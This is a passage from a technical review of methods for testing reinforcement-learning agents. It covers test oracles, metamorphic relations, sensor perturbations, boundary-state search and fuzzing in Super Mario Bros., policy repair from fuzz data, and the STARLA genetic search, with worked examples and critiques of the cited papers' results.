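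With 15 policies, a test that 12 fail scores 0.8 and one that 14 fail scores 0.93. A test that all 15 fail scores 0, the same as a test that all 15 pass. The method also sorts tests into cells by how the policies behave and keeps only the hardest test in each cell, so that the tests stay varied.

*Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* reports experiments on compact versions of four Atari games, where a policy failed a test if the game ended within ten steps. The candidate tests came from MDPFuzz, which had searched for failures of a single policy. The set of policies confirmed that 89% of the candidates were solvable in Seaquest, 74% in Asterix, 63% in Breakout and 38% in Space Invaders.

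*Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* suggests that many of the unconfirmed tests are impossible. That is plausible, but the method can also miss solvable tests, as the Space Invaders results show. About 88% of a separate set of strong policies failed even the confirmed tests there. If 15 policies each had an 88% chance of failing a solvable test, independently of one another, all of them would fail it about 15% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because the same training script produced all the policies, so their failures are likely to overlap.

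The method filtered tests as intended. On average, the separate policies failed the tests it selected from MDPFuzz's failures 5 to 17 percentage points more often than tests selected with a single policy. But a test that is hard for most policies is not always the most useful one for a particular agent. If 14 policies pass a test and only the agent of interest fails, the failure is clearly due to that agent, but the test scores only 0.07 and any harder test in the same cell replaces it.

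Training a set of policies takes a lot of computation, though developers may already have some. *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann, 2026) compares the final policy with earlier versions from its training. If any of these does better from some state, the final policy has a flaw there. An earlier version can help even if it never reaches the goal, because the method can switch between policies during a run and combine the parts each handles well. On planning problems, this method matched the best existing oracles, and combining it with them worked better still.

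### Metamorphic oracles

Some requirements have no obvious threshold for passing. A lander may touch down safely but burn far too much fuel, and nobody may know how much an optimal policy would need. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by comparing two runs using a metamorphic relation, which states how a program's output should change when its input changes in a known way.

*Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) gives the example of a program that computes factorials. Its answer for $n+1$ should be $n+1$ times its answer for $n$, and a tester can check this without knowing the correct value of either factorial. If the relation fails, the program is wrong, but a wrong program can also satisfy the relation, such as one that always returns 0.

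A tester can write similar rules about an agent's actions. For example, Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) suggest in their paper on the policy-testing tool *Gimitest* that a lander should use more thrust when gravity is stronger. But a task may have several good solutions, so an agent can break such a rule without doing anything wrong.

Eniser and colleagues compare outcomes instead. If an agent fails more often on an easier version of a task than on the harder one, its failures on the easier version are at least partly avoidable. They call state $t$ a relaxation of state $s$ if any policy that works from $s$ can be adapted to work at least as well from $t$. It follows that

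$$P(\pi,t) > P(\pi,s) \ge P^*(s) \ge P^*(t).$$

The tester observes the first inequality. The second holds because no policy beats the best one, and the last holds because $t$ is easier. Together they give $P(\pi,t) > P^*(t)$, the condition for blaming the policy, so the tester doesn't have to work out what the best policy is.

Highway, one of the test environments, is a two-lane road on which the other cars keep their lane and speed. Suppose the agent starts behind three cars and crashes in 10% of runs. When the tester removes one car, the agent crashes in 30%. It could have driven as if the missing car were still there and crashed in at most 10% of runs, so at least 20 of the 30 percentage points are due to its policy. This argument may not hold if other drivers speed up to fill the gap, because removing a car could then make the task harder.

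To find such cases, Eniser and colleagues collected varied game states by random walks. When the agent failed from one of these states, they tried up to 500 harder versions of it, each with an extra car at a safe distance, and kept the simulator's random draws fixed. If the agent passed any of these versions, the original failure was avoidable. When the agent passed from the original state, they could remove cars to look for an easier version that it failed.

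Highway is small enough to compute exactly which failures are avoidable. On average, the oracle identified 71.2 of 79.8 avoidable failures. A simpler rule, that the agent should choose the same action in the easier version as in the harder one it passed, identified only 40.3. With fixed random draws and a valid relaxation, the oracle never reports an impossible test. But it misses failures when the agent also fails all the harder versions, so it probably works worst on weak agents.

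Eniser and colleagues also compared failure probabilities directly, using 50 runs per state, but this gives a weaker guarantee. If the agent's true failure rate is 10% everywhere, some of 500 harder versions of a state will almost certainly look safer than the original by chance. The researchers made one such comparison for each failure found with fixed draws in Lunar Lander, and confirmed 98% of these failures.

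They designed their relaxations by hand. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* derives them automatically for planning problems, where a complete model shows which states offer at least the same possibilities as others. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision Language Action Enabled Robots* (2026) explores metamorphic relations for robots that follow written instructions using camera images, because the usual oracles check whether the robot completed the task but not how well.

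### Misleading the agent's sensors

Many researchers test agents with adversarial attacks, which usually make small changes to what the agent observes so that it chooses a bad action. Zolfagharian and colleagues object that these attacks produce unrealistic states and measure robustness instead of whether the agent meets its requirements.

The objection is strongest when an attack changes the world itself, for example by moving a car to a place it could not have reached, but many attacks don't do this. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) uses a model in which the attacker can shift each number the agent observes by at most $\varepsilon$. The environment continues from the true state, so a car would always be somewhere it could have reached.

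Sensors sometimes give wrong readings. Gross and colleagues describe a lander that fires its engine too late and crashes because its altitude reading is too high. They treat random noise as a special case of an adversarial attack, since both reveal that the policy is sensitive to particular inputs.

That answers part of the objection, but an attacker chooses the worst error at every step, which ordinary noise rarely produces. Suppose the lander crashes only if its altimeter reads too high ten times in a row. If each reading is equally likely to be too high or too low, this happens in about one in a thousand sets of ten readings, but an attacker can make it happen every time. A badly calibrated altimeter could also read too high every time, so this particular attack is realistic. But a small $\varepsilon$ excludes some ordinary faults, such as a camera that freezes on an old image.

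*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a strong enough attack can also make the task practically unsolvable. In Mountain Car, an attacker who could shift the velocity reading by 0.07 could keep it at zero. An agent that remembered earlier positions could still work out which way the car was moving, but one that reacted only to the current reading would have very little information to act on. Showing that such a test is fair requires a second policy that passes it with the same misleading readings.

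Small attacks are less likely to have this problem. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) observes that the true state and the altered observation usually call for the same best action, so an ideal policy would mostly be unaffected. The size of the error should therefore come from the sensor's specification. If an altimeter is accurate to within two metres, a lander that crashes because of one-metre errors has a fault that its developers need to fix, but a crash caused by fifty-metre errors is weak evidence of a fault in the policy.

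## Boundary states and fuzzed action sequences

A crash often becomes unavoidable some time before it happens, so it is useful to test an agent just before that point. To test safety, Tappler and colleagues run a simple search program on the task, record the states where it ran into trouble, and start the trained agent from those states. To test performance as well, they let the agent take over from many other states, which they reach by varying the search program's solution.

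### Unsafe, bad and boundary states

Their definitions separate the accident from the point at which nobody can prevent it:

- An unsafe state is one in which the agent has already violated safety, such as losing a life in Super Mario Bros. It ends the episode.
- A bad state is one from which every policy reaches an unsafe state with probability 1. Mario is in a bad state when he is falling into a pit and no button can save him.
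- A boundary state is not bad, but at least one action there can lead to a bad state.

The car from the previous section travels at 20 metres per second and needs 25 metres to stop. Suppose it chooses an action every tenth of a second, so it covers 2 metres per step if it doesn't brake. When a wall is 26 metres ahead, the car is in a boundary state. It can still stop in time if it brakes now, but coasting for one more step leaves 24 metres, which puts it in a bad state more than a second before the collision.

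The definitions work less well when the environment is random. A state from which the best policy crashes 99% of the time does not count as bad, because failure isn't certain. If every action on an icy road carried a small risk of an unstoppable skid, every state on that road would count as a boundary state, although no choice of action avoids the risk. The importance rank of Pranger and colleagues handles such cases better because it measures how much the choice of action changes the chance of staying safe. Without randomness, boundary states are the states with a rank of 1.

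*Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) uses the term "boundary state" differently. It describes GenBo, a tool that changes a simulated car's position, velocity and orientation on a fixed track to find pairs of states at the boundary where a particular driving network starts to misbehave. This boundary depends on the network, whereas a boundary state in Tappler and colleagues' sense depends only on the environment and the available actions.

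### Finding them with a depth-first search

Working out the bad states exactly would require a model of the environment, so Tappler and colleagues estimate them by trial and error in the simulator:

1. From the current state, try the first action on the list.
2. If it leads to a new state that is not unsafe, continue from there.
3. If it leads to an unsafe state or one the search has already visited, go back and try the next action.
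4. If every action from a state has failed, mark the state as explored and back up one step further.
5. Stop on reaching the goal.

The reference trace is the path that remains after removing all the explored states. It solves the task, though not necessarily well. A state on this path is a boundary state if the search first took a failing branch from it and had to backtrack.

Tappler and colleagues illustrate this with eleven states, $s_0$ to $s_{10}$, and two actions, $a$ and $b$. Action $a$ takes the search from $s_0$ to $s_1$, where it tries $a$ again and enters a branch containing $s_2$, $s_3$, $s_4$ and $s_5$. Nothing in that branch leads to the goal, so the search returns to $s_1$ and tries $b$, which leads to $s_6$. From there $a$ leads to $s_7$. Another $a$ leads into a failing branch with $s_8$ and $s_9$, so the search returns to $s_7$, tries $b$ and reaches the goal, $s_{10}$.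 The reference trace is

$$s_0 \xrightarrow{a} s_1 \xrightarrow{b} s_6 \xrightarrow{a} s_7 \xrightarrow{b} s_{10},$$

and the boundary states are $s_1$ and $s_7$, where the search had to turn back.

The boundary states the search finds depend on the order in which it tries actions. If it tries jumping first at the edge of a pit, Mario clears the pit. The search then never tries running on, which would have killed him, so that edge does not become a test. The search also covers only one route through the level.

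The search can also mark harmless states as boundary states. In a grid world, for example, it may enter a dead-end corridor that contains no lava, find only squares it has already visited, and back out. The corridor's squares are then explored, so its entrance counts as a boundary state even though there is no danger nearby. This can't easily happen when Mario only moves right, but it matters for tasks in which the agent can turn around.

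Recognising visited states saves a lot of time, especially if the search ignores irrelevant details. Tappler and colleagues suggest leaving out the elapsed time, because no two moments of a game would match if states included the level's clock.

### How often to repeat an action

In a random environment, one try doesn't show everything an action can do, so the search repeats each action. If an outcome has probability $p$, the chance of missing it in $n$ tries is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to $1-c$, where $c$ is the desired confidence, gives the number of repetitions:

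$$rep(c,p) = \frac{\log(1-c)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For $p = 0.1$ and $c = 0.9$ the result is 21.9, so the search needs 22 repetitions.

The formula only covers one rare outcome at a time, although Tappler and colleagues write that it ensures the search observes all possible states with probability at least $c$. Suppose a level has 50 places where a rare outcome occurs with probability 0.1, independently of the others. With 22 repetitions at each place, the probability of observing any particular outcome is 0.9015, but the probability of observing all 50 is $0.9015^{50}$, or about 0.6%. Raising that to 90% takes about 59 repetitions at each place.

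Going from 22 to 59 repetitions is feasible. Choosing $p$ is harder, because a tester who can only run the simulator doesn't know the probability of its rarest outcome. If that probability is 0.001, 22 repetitions catch the outcome about 2% of the time, and catching it with 90% confidence takes 2,302 repetitions.

The search may overlook a boundary state if it misses a rare accident, or wrongly treat a state as having no way out if it misses a rare escape. It also follows any outcome it sees, so the reference trace can include a lucky outcome, and replaying the same actions may then take the agent somewhere else.

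### Three safety test suites

Each safety test replays a fixed list of actions and then hands control to the agent. Let $\tau_d$ be the first $d$ actions of the reference trace, and let $D$ contain the number of steps from the start to each boundary state. Tappler and colleagues define three sets of tests:

$$ST = \{\tau_d : d \in D\}$$

$$IT(m) = \{\tau_{d+j} : d \in D,\ -m \le j \le m\}$$

$$AC(k) = \{\tau_{d-k} \cdot c : d \in D,\ c \in A^k\}$$

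The simple boundary suite, $ST$, starts the agent at each boundary state. The boundary interval suite, $IT(m)$, also starts it at states up to $m$ steps earlier or later on the reference trace, much as testers of ordinary programs pick inputs around a boundary. The action-coverage suite, $AC(k)$, starts $k$ steps before each boundary state and plays every possible sequence of $k$ actions before the agent takes over.

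In the eleven-state example, the boundary states lie one and three steps from the start, which gives these tests:

| Suite | Scripted actions | Where the agent takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Simple boundary | $a$; $aba$ | $s_1$; $s_7$ |
| Boundary interval, $m=1$ | none; $a$; $ab$; $aba$ | $s_0$; $s_1$; $s_6$; $s_7$ |
| Action coverage, $k=1$ | $a$; $b$; $aba$; $abb$ | $s_1$; unknown; $s_7$; unknown |

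The interval suite would also include $abab$, but this sequence already reaches the goal, and Tappler and colleagues discard tests whose scripted actions consistently end the episode.

A test fails if the agent reaches an unsafe state within $l$ steps of taking over, and passes otherwise. $l$ has to be much larger than the number of steps to the nearest danger, or Mario could pass a test while still falling. Because the agent and environment may be random, the tester runs each test several times and records the share of runs that fail.

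Each test in the simple and interval suites comes with evidence that it can be solved. The reference trace continues safely from every state on it, so in a deterministic environment a failure from one of these states is the agent's fault, and the tester doesn't need a second policy to show this. Tappler and colleagues stay on the reference trace for this reason.

The action-coverage suite lacks this guarantee. In the example, the search never tried $b$ from $s_0$ or $s_6$, so the resulting states may be inescapable. A scripted action might send Mario over the edge of a pit just before the agent takes over. If he hasn't died yet, the test is valid and the failure is attributed to the agent. Failures in this suite therefore need a separate check of whether the agent could have escaped. The suite also grows quickly, because with five actions and $k=2$ there are 25 tests for every boundary state.

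### Fuzz traces and performance tests

A safe agent can still play badly. Ideally, a tester would compare its score with the best possible score, but that is rarely available. Tappler and colleagues instead compare the agent with fuzz traces, which are action sequences that a genetic algorithm produces from the reference trace.

The first population contains only the actions of the reference trace. In each generation, the algorithm creates a fixed number of new action traces, choosing fitter parents more often, and runs them in the simulator. It keeps the fittest trace from every generation for the performance tests. The fitness of a trace $\tau$ is

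$$F(\tau) = \lambda_{cov}\, f_c(\tau) + \lambda_{pos}\, r_{pos}(\tau) + \lambda_{neg}\,\big(1 - |r_{neg}(\tau)|\big).$$

Here $r_{pos}$ is the positive reward that the trace collected, mostly for progress through the level, and $r_{neg}$ is the negative reward, mostly for time spent. The algorithm divides each by the largest value in the current generation. The coverage term $f_c$ rewards a trace for reaching states that no earlier generation visited. If $Cov(\tau)$ is the set of states that the trace visits and $Cov_{prev}$ the set that earlier generations visited, it should be

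$$f_c(\tau) = \frac{|Cov(\tau) \setminus Cov_{prev}|}{\max_{\tau'} |Cov(\tau') \setminus Cov_{prev}|},$$

where the maximum is over the current generation.

The published formula subtracts the sets the other way round, which would count the old states that a trace fails to visit. Suppose earlier generations visited 1,000 states. One trace visits 300 states, of which 100 are new. In another, the agent dies after visiting 20 old states. The intended formula gives these traces 100 and 0, but the printed one gives them 800 and 980, so the trace where the agent dies early would score higher. Tappler and colleagues describe the term in words as the number of newly visited states, so the printed formula is almost certainly a misprint.

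For Super Mario Bros., the weights are 2 for coverage, 1.5 for positive reward and 1 for negative reward. A trace with the most new states, 80% of the best positive reward and 60% of the largest negative reward scores $2 + 1.2 + 0.4 = 3.6$. A trace with a tenth as many new states, the best positive reward and half the largest negative reward scores $0.2 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.2$.

A quarter of new traces came from crossover, which joins the first $i$ actions of one parent to everything after the first $i$ actions of another. The rest came from mutation, which makes one or more edits to a trace. Each edit inserts, removes or changes a stretch of up to 15 actions at a random place, or appends one to the end. After each edit, the algorithm stops with probability 0.2. On average, a mutated trace gets five edits of eight actions each, or about 40 actions in total.

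These operations do not depend on Mario's position. Removing five actions near the start makes every later jump happen five steps early, so Mario probably falls into a pit in many of the new traces. But the simulator runs every trace from the beginning, so none of them describes an impossible episode. Splicing episodes together, as Zolfagharian and colleagues do, can produce one.

The main performance test then compares the agent with these traces from many starting points:

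1. Pick a random fuzz trace and play its first 20 actions.
2. From the state this reaches, play the rest of the trace and record the total reward.
3. Return to the same state, let the agent play until the episode ends, and record its total reward, including what the first 20 actions earned.
4. Repeat this for several traces and average the results.
5. Do the same with the first 40 actions, then 60, and so on until too few traces are long enough.

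If a trace earns 600 points up to the state where the agent takes over and 900 after it, the trace's total is 1,500. An agent that earns only 500 from that state has a total of 1,100, which is 400 less.

The traces are a demanding benchmark in one respect, because the algorithm chose them after seeing how they turned out, while the agent has to react to each situation as it comes. But they aren't guaranteed to be close to optimal, so beating them doesn't prove that an agent plays well. The comparison also gets easier for the agent as the scripted part gets longer, because both totals share more of their reward and the agent is already past most of the dangers when it takes over.

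### Results in Super Mario Bros.

Tappler and colleagues tested agents from a public tutorial, trained with a variant of the deep Q-network. The agents saw the last four frames of the game in greyscale. They earned up to 5 points per step for moving right, lost points for time and lost 25 for dying. They came with three sets of actions:

- *2-moves* could only run fast and jump to the right.
- *basic* could also run slowly to the left and right.
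- *right-complex* could not run left but could press up and down, which gave it the largest set.

The search for the reference trace used only the two moves of the *2-moves* agent. It took a few minutes on a laptop, and fuzzing for 50 generations of 50 traces took a few hours. Training had taken several days on a computing cluster.

Each agent took over for 40 steps at a time, ten times per safety test. After 80,000 training episodes, *2-moves* failed 10% of the simple boundary tests and *right-complex* failed about 38%. Every suite found failures in every agent. The *right-complex* agent did best at the early boundary states, which it had visited most often in training. At the third and fourth boundary states, the interval suite, which moves the takeover point by a few steps, exposed failures that the simple suite had missed.

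On the game's second level, which has more boundary states, agents trained for that level did much worse. *2-moves* was again the safest, but at several boundary states it failed in nearly every run.

Ten runs give only a rough failure rate for a single state. For example, at one boundary state, the simple suite found failures in an agent, but a larger suite that included the same test found none. Tappler and colleagues attribute this to chance.

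In the performance tests, no agent performed nearly as well as the fuzz traces after 20,000 episodes. After 80,000, only *2-moves* outperformed them from early takeover points, and *basic* had barely improved. Tappler and colleagues suggest that having more actions may make an agent less robust, and that being able to run left gives *basic* many more states to learn about.

That is plausible, but the comparison isn't entirely fair to the larger action sets. The scripted part of each safety test consists of fast runs and jumps, which is all *2-moves* does. An agent that often slows down may rarely approach a pit at full speed, so it would take over in situations it has seldom practised. Each combination of settings also appears to have had only one training run, and agents trained with identical settings can differ a good deal.

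#### Reward and safety

Tappler and colleagues also asked whether agents with higher rewards were safer. After 20,000 episodes, the safest agent, *basic*, had the lowest reward in the safety tests, but after 80,000, the safest agent, *2-moves*, had the highest. Across all agents, test suites and four stages of training, the correlation between failure frequency and average reward was −0.7.

The correlation of −0.7 supports judging safety by reward less than it appears to, because it accounts for only about half of the variation ($0.7^2 = 0.49$). Part of the correlation also comes from how reward is calculated, since an agent that dies during a test loses 25 points and everything it could have earned afterwards. Muškardin's finding that agents with equal average rewards can have very different failure rates is a better guide to whether reward indicates safety.

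A penalty five times the largest single-step reward didn't make *right-complex* more careful, perhaps partly because the discount factor is 0.9. A 25-point penalty twenty steps in the future is worth only $25 \times 0.9^{20}$, or about 3 points, when the agent decides, which is less than the reward for one good step.

Tappler and colleagues tried to make death matter more by rewarding agents only for completing a section of the level, defeating an enemy or collecting a power-up. After 20,000 episodes, the agents trained this way were less safe than the originals in all but one comparison. The retrained agents also scored poorly, so they may have learned less because rewards were rarer.

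### What the method requires

The search has to return to earlier states to try other actions. A game emulator can do this by saving and reloading, or by replaying the same buttons if nothing is random, but a physical robot can't. The search also has to be able to solve the task. In Super Mario Bros. a mistake usually kills Mario within moments, so the search only has to back up a little. If there are two possible actions at each step and a mistake becomes fatal only after 20 steps, there can be $2^{20}$, or about a million, sequences to rule out before the search backs up to the mistake. After 100 steps there can be about $10^{30}$. Merging similar states reduces these numbers, but the method would still work poorly in a game where Mario needed a key he had left behind at the start.

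Training an agent can be worthwhile even for a task that a simple search can solve. The search can fail thousands of times and resume from a saved state, while an agent has to survive on its first attempt and cope with situations that the search never encountered. Some tasks suit both, but many of the ones people care about most, such as driving in traffic, are difficult for a search. Tappler and colleagues note that fuzzing can also start from a human demonstration. But a demonstration has no failed branches, so it wouldn't supply the boundary states for the safety tests.

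Searching with only two moves also affects which states count as boundary states. Mario might be able to escape a supposedly bad state by slowing down or running left, which would make the state before it less critical than it appears from the search. The tests in the simple and interval suites are still fair, because all three agents had the two moves that Mario uses to escape in the reference trace.

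The missing boundary states are a bigger concern. A state where running and jumping are both safe but slowing down is fatal would never appear in the tests, and only the agents with more actions could fail there. Searching with the agent's full set of actions would solve this, but it would make the search much larger.

### Repairing a policy with fuzzing data

The fuzz traces show how to get past many of the places where an agent fails, so they can also be used for training. *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data* (Tappler, Pferscher et al., 2024) uses them to train new agents and to repair existing ones.

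They collected every successful trace from 5,000 fuzzing episodes and trained the agent with an algorithm that uses these traces as demonstrations. The algorithm first trains the network on the demonstrations alone, pushing the Q-values of the demonstrated actions above those of the alternatives. The agent then plays on its own, but half the data for each update still comes from the demonstrations.

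They compared these agents after 15,000 episodes of play with ordinary agents after 20,000, so that both had the same budget. The two kinds of agent performed similarly on the first and fourth levels of Super Mario Bros. On the second and third levels, which require more precise jumps, the agents with demonstrations learned well, while the ordinary agents hardly made progress. Fifty demonstrations per level played by one of the researchers worked slightly better than the fuzz traces on most levels, but fuzzing took no human effort and at most about two hours of computing per level.

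The repair starts from the boundary states where an agent failed its safety tests. These tests differ slightly from the 2022 version, because they replace 1% of the agent's actions with random ones to see whether it keeps a safe distance from danger. The repair then works as follows:

1. Collect all the steps from the fuzz traces that took place near a failure. In Super Mario Bros., "near" means within roughly the horizontal distance that Mario covers during a test.
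2. Let the faulty agent play, and store its episodes as ordinary experience.
3. Train the network on a mixture of both, raising the share of fuzz data gradually from zero to a half so that its behaviour doesn't change abruptly.
4. Let the agent play another 5,000 episodes while training on the same mixture.
5. Test it again, add any new failures to the list and repeat if necessary.

On level 3, one round of repair brought the failure rate close to zero, but the agents' scores were low. They kept failing at a point that none of the 31 tests covered, so an agent could pass almost the whole suite and still be unable to finish the level. The researchers added demonstrations from around that point and strengthened the training. After a second round of repair, the scores were high and the failure rate was still low.

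On level 4, the first round made the agents less safe overall. It fixed most of the original failures but caused new ones elsewhere. After the second round, only one test still failed, in three of five runs. Simply training the original agents for another 15,000 episodes did not improve safety on level 3 and could make it worse on level 4.

Tappler and colleagues also repaired an agent in a grid world with three rooms and lava. They report that the share of failed tests fell from 0.16 to 0.0062, but the chart's scale ends at 0.03, so the starting value was probably 0.016. If so, the repair removed about 60% of failures, rather than the 96% that the reported figures imply.

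For each level, all five repair runs started from the same faulty agent, so it is unclear how well the method works on other agents. The researchers also tested the repaired agents at the same boundary states that had guided the repair, where good results are to be expected. As level 3 shows, such results may be weak evidence of how an agent performs in the rest of the task.

### Testing a repair with other search methods

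In 2026 Kang and colleagues ran the kind of check this calls for. They collected the failures that five fuzzers and random testing found in a BipedalWalker agent, and retrained the agent separately on each collection. They trained on the failures themselves, mixed with normal experience, whereas Tappler and colleagues had used examples of safe behaviour near a failure. They then ran all six methods again on each repaired agent for twelve hours.

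The table shows how the number of failures changed for four of the repaired agents under each fuzzer. QDFuzz searches for varied failures, SeqDivFuzz cuts tests short when they resemble earlier ones, and CureFuzz favours unfamiliar situations.

| Source of the failures used for repair | Found by the same method | Found by random testing | Found by MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| QDFuzz | −41.5% | +15.1% | +30.7% |
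| MDPFuzz | −19.5% | −10.7% | −19.5% |
| SeqDivFuzz | −11.8% | −17.5% | −6.7% |
| CureFuzz | 0% | +47.8% | +26.1% |

The QDFuzz repair was the best when tested with QDFuzz itself, but random testing and MDPFuzz found more failures after that repair than before it. Only the SeqDivFuzz repair reduced the number of failures found by all six methods, even though SeqDivFuzz had supplied just 85 failures, compared with 8,952 from MDPFuzz. A small, varied set may be more useful for repair than a large one, but this result comes from a single agent in a single environment.

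Kang and colleagues also ran each repaired agent on 1,000 random configurations they had set aside. The original agent failed on 1.6% of them. The agent repaired with QDFuzz failed on 1.9%, and its new failures, on configurations the original agent had passed, made up 1.5% of all 1,000. So the repair fixed about 12 of the original 16 failures and introduced about 15 others.

With so few failures, small changes in the overall failure rate mean little. After the repair based on random testing, the agent failed on 2.6% of the reserved configurations, although twelve hours of random testing found 8.1% fewer failures than before the repair. To tell whether a repair worked, a developer needs a larger reserved set and should search for failures with a method that was not used in the repair.

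## Genetic search over whole episodes

Tappler and colleagues run every new action sequence in the simulator, which takes a long time when episodes are slow. Zolfagharian and colleagues' method, STARLA, builds new episodes mostly from recordings and leaves most of the simulation until the end. It requires the agent to have a fixed set of actions and a deterministic policy, but the environment may be random.

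The search starts from recordings of the agent playing from random starting states, and each generation goes through five steps:

1. Score the episodes with three fitness functions.
2. With probability 0.75, splice two episodes to make two new ones.
3. Occasionally change one state in an episode and let the agent play on from there.
4. Store every episode that passes the threshold for at least one fitness function in an archive.
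5. Choose the episodes that survive into the next generation.

In the experiments, the search stopped after at most ten generations. STARLA then ran the episodes it had found on the agent to check which ones actually failed.

### Three scores for an episode

The search tries to make all three scores as low as possible:

$$f_1(e) = \sum_i r_i, \qquad f_2(e) = 1 - \Pr\nolimits_f(e),$$

$$f_3(e) = \frac{1}{|e|}\sum_{i}\Big(P(a_i \mid s_i) - \max_{a \neq a_i} P(a \mid s_i)\Big).$$

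The total reward, $f_1$, may be a poor guide to failures in Cart-Pole. The agent earns one point per step, so episodes in which the pole falls almost immediately score lowest. An episode in which the pole falls after 40 steps is below the reward threshold of 70, but it is a failure only if the cart leaves the track. Reward is more useful in the version of Mountain Car tested, because going over the left edge earns the lowest reward.

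In $f_2$, $\Pr_f(e)$ is the probability of failure that the random forest predicts from an episode's Q-value groups. For Cart-Pole, Zolfagharian and colleagues trained the forest on 1,500 random runs and 611 episodes from the agent's own training. They favoured late training episodes because the agent behaved differently early on.

The forest can only use groups that occurred in its training data, a limitation that *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) also raises. When Zolfagharian and colleagues reran the Cart-Pole agent, they found an average of 209 new groups, compared with 1,035 known ones. In Mountain Car, they found eight new groups, compared with 93 known ones.

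The last score, $f_3$, is the average gap between the probability of the chosen action and that of the runner-up. If the agent gives "left" a probability of 0.52 and "right" 0.48, the gap is 0.04, the threshold that Zolfagharian and colleagues use. A small change to such a state can easily lead the agent to choose a different action, so it is a good place to splice or mutate. However, an agent may be undecided because both actions are equally safe.

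### Choosing the survivors with MOSA

STARLA selects survivors with the Many-Objective Sorting Algorithm (MOSA). Panichella, Kifetew and Tonella (2015) developed MOSA in *Reformulating Branch Coverage as a Many-Objective Optimization Problem* to generate tests for Java classes. They treat each branch in the code as a separate objective, so there may be hundreds.

Multi-objective searches usually rank tests by dominance. A test dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. When each of hundreds of branches is an objective, most tests are better than the others they are compared with on some branch, so few tests dominate any others and the ranking does little to guide the search. MOSA puts the test closest to each uncovered branch at the top and ranks only the remaining tests by dominance. On 64 Java classes, it achieved significantly higher coverage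 in 66% of cases than a method that combined all branches into one score.

Suppose four episodes have these scores in STARLA:

| Episode | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | $f_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| B | 100 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| C | 120 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| D | 110 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

A, B and C each have the best value for one score, so MOSA ranks them first. D ranks below them and is dominated by A. MOSA was built for hundreds of objectives, far more than STARLA's three, but Zolfagharian and colleagues chose it so that testers could add a separate failure predictor for each type of failure.

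### Splicing two episodes

For crossover, STARLA picks a fit episode and a random step in it, then looks for another episode that passes through the same abstract state and swaps the endings of the two. If it finds no match, it starts again with a new episode and step.

The following Mountain Car example shows what can go wrong. Each state lists position, then velocity, and the two states after the join belong to the same abstract state.

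| Episode | Before the join | Action | After the join |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−0.520, 0.020) | right | (−0.499, 0.021) |
| B | (−0.503, 0.022) | right | (−0.480, 0.023) |
| Opening of A, ending of B | (−0.520, 0.020) | right | (−0.480, 0.023) |

The spliced episode is physically impossible. The car moves 0.040 in one step, but in Mountain Car the change in position equals the new velocity, which is only 0.023. Matching the abstract states makes such joins less likely but does not prevent them. The agent may also still choose different actions from those recorded.

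Mutation avoids the mismatch in actions because the agent chooses its own actions from the altered state onwards, even though it might never reach that state by itself. For a driving agent, Zolfagharian and colleagues suggest changing the weather or the brightness of the camera image, or adding small black rectangles that imitate dust on the lens.

### Running the spliced episodes

After the search, STARLA sets the simulator to the first state of each spliced episode and lets the agent play. When the agent chooses an action that differs from the recorded one, STARLA shows it the recorded state instead of the true one. If the agent then chooses the recorded action, the simulator carries it out from the true state and the run continues. Otherwise, STARLA discards the episode.

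A failure found this way is physically possible, since the simulator executed every action. But the agent usually wouldn't reach it on its own. In the standard versions of Mountain Car and Cart-Pole, only the start is random. A deterministic agent that starts as in episode A and receives the true state throughout will repeat episode A. So if a splice with A's opening leads to a new failure, the agent must have received at least one false state.

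Zolfagharian and colleagues defend the replacements by pointing out that real sensors are imperfect and that the replaced states were very similar to the true ones. But this means the method partly tests robustness to sensor errors, and they criticise adversarial attacks for doing the same. Their argument is stronger for environments with random events during the episode, where a gust of wind might cause the jump at the join.

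Their evidence of similarity is also weak. They measured cosine distance, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their lengths, and found it was below 0.25 for 94% of the deviations in Cart-Pole and 99% in Mountain Car. On raw Mountain Car values, the cosine distance is 0 between a car at rest at the left edge, (−1.2, 0), and one at rest near the bottom of the valley, (−0.5, 0). It is about 0.04 between two cars at −0.5 moving in opposite directions at top speed. Almost any two states on the left side of the valley would count as similar.

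### The comparison with random testing

Zolfagharian and colleagues ran STARLA 20 times on each task and compared it with 100 random samples of the same number of episodes. The smaller episode counts include only the mutated episodes and the final runs. The larger counts also include the 1,500 random episodes that start the search, along with any failures among them.

| Task | Episodes run | Failures with STARLA | Failures with random testing |
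|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 5,441 | 2,367 (44%) | 1,789 (33%) |
| Cart-Pole | 6,941 | 2,861 (41%) | 2,291 (33%) |
| Mountain Car | 2,948 | 466 (16%) | 390 (13%) |
| Mountain Car | 4,448 | 657 (15%) | 591 (13%) |

All four differences are statistically significant, but STARLA's advantage is modest. In Mountain Car, it ran an average of 2,809 episodes that it had selected as likely failures. Even if all 466 failures were among these episodes, their failure rate was only 17%, compared with 13% for random episodes. The forest had classified recorded episodes with 99% accuracy, but that accuracy apparently did not carry over to spliced ones.

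The final runs use up most of the simulation that splicing was meant to save. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also notes this drawback. In Cart-Pole, the final runs took 5,313 of the 5,441 episodes.

The comparison also leaves out the time the search takes. STARLA took 65 minutes on average for Mountain Car. Kang and colleagues later ran about 14 episodes a second on their own hardware. At that speed, random testing could run nearly 55,000 episodes in 65 minutes and, with a 13% failure rate, would find about 7,000 failures. Zolfagharian and colleagues acknowledge that random testing may do better when simulation is fast and argue that STARLA is meant for slow simulators, but they did not test it on one.

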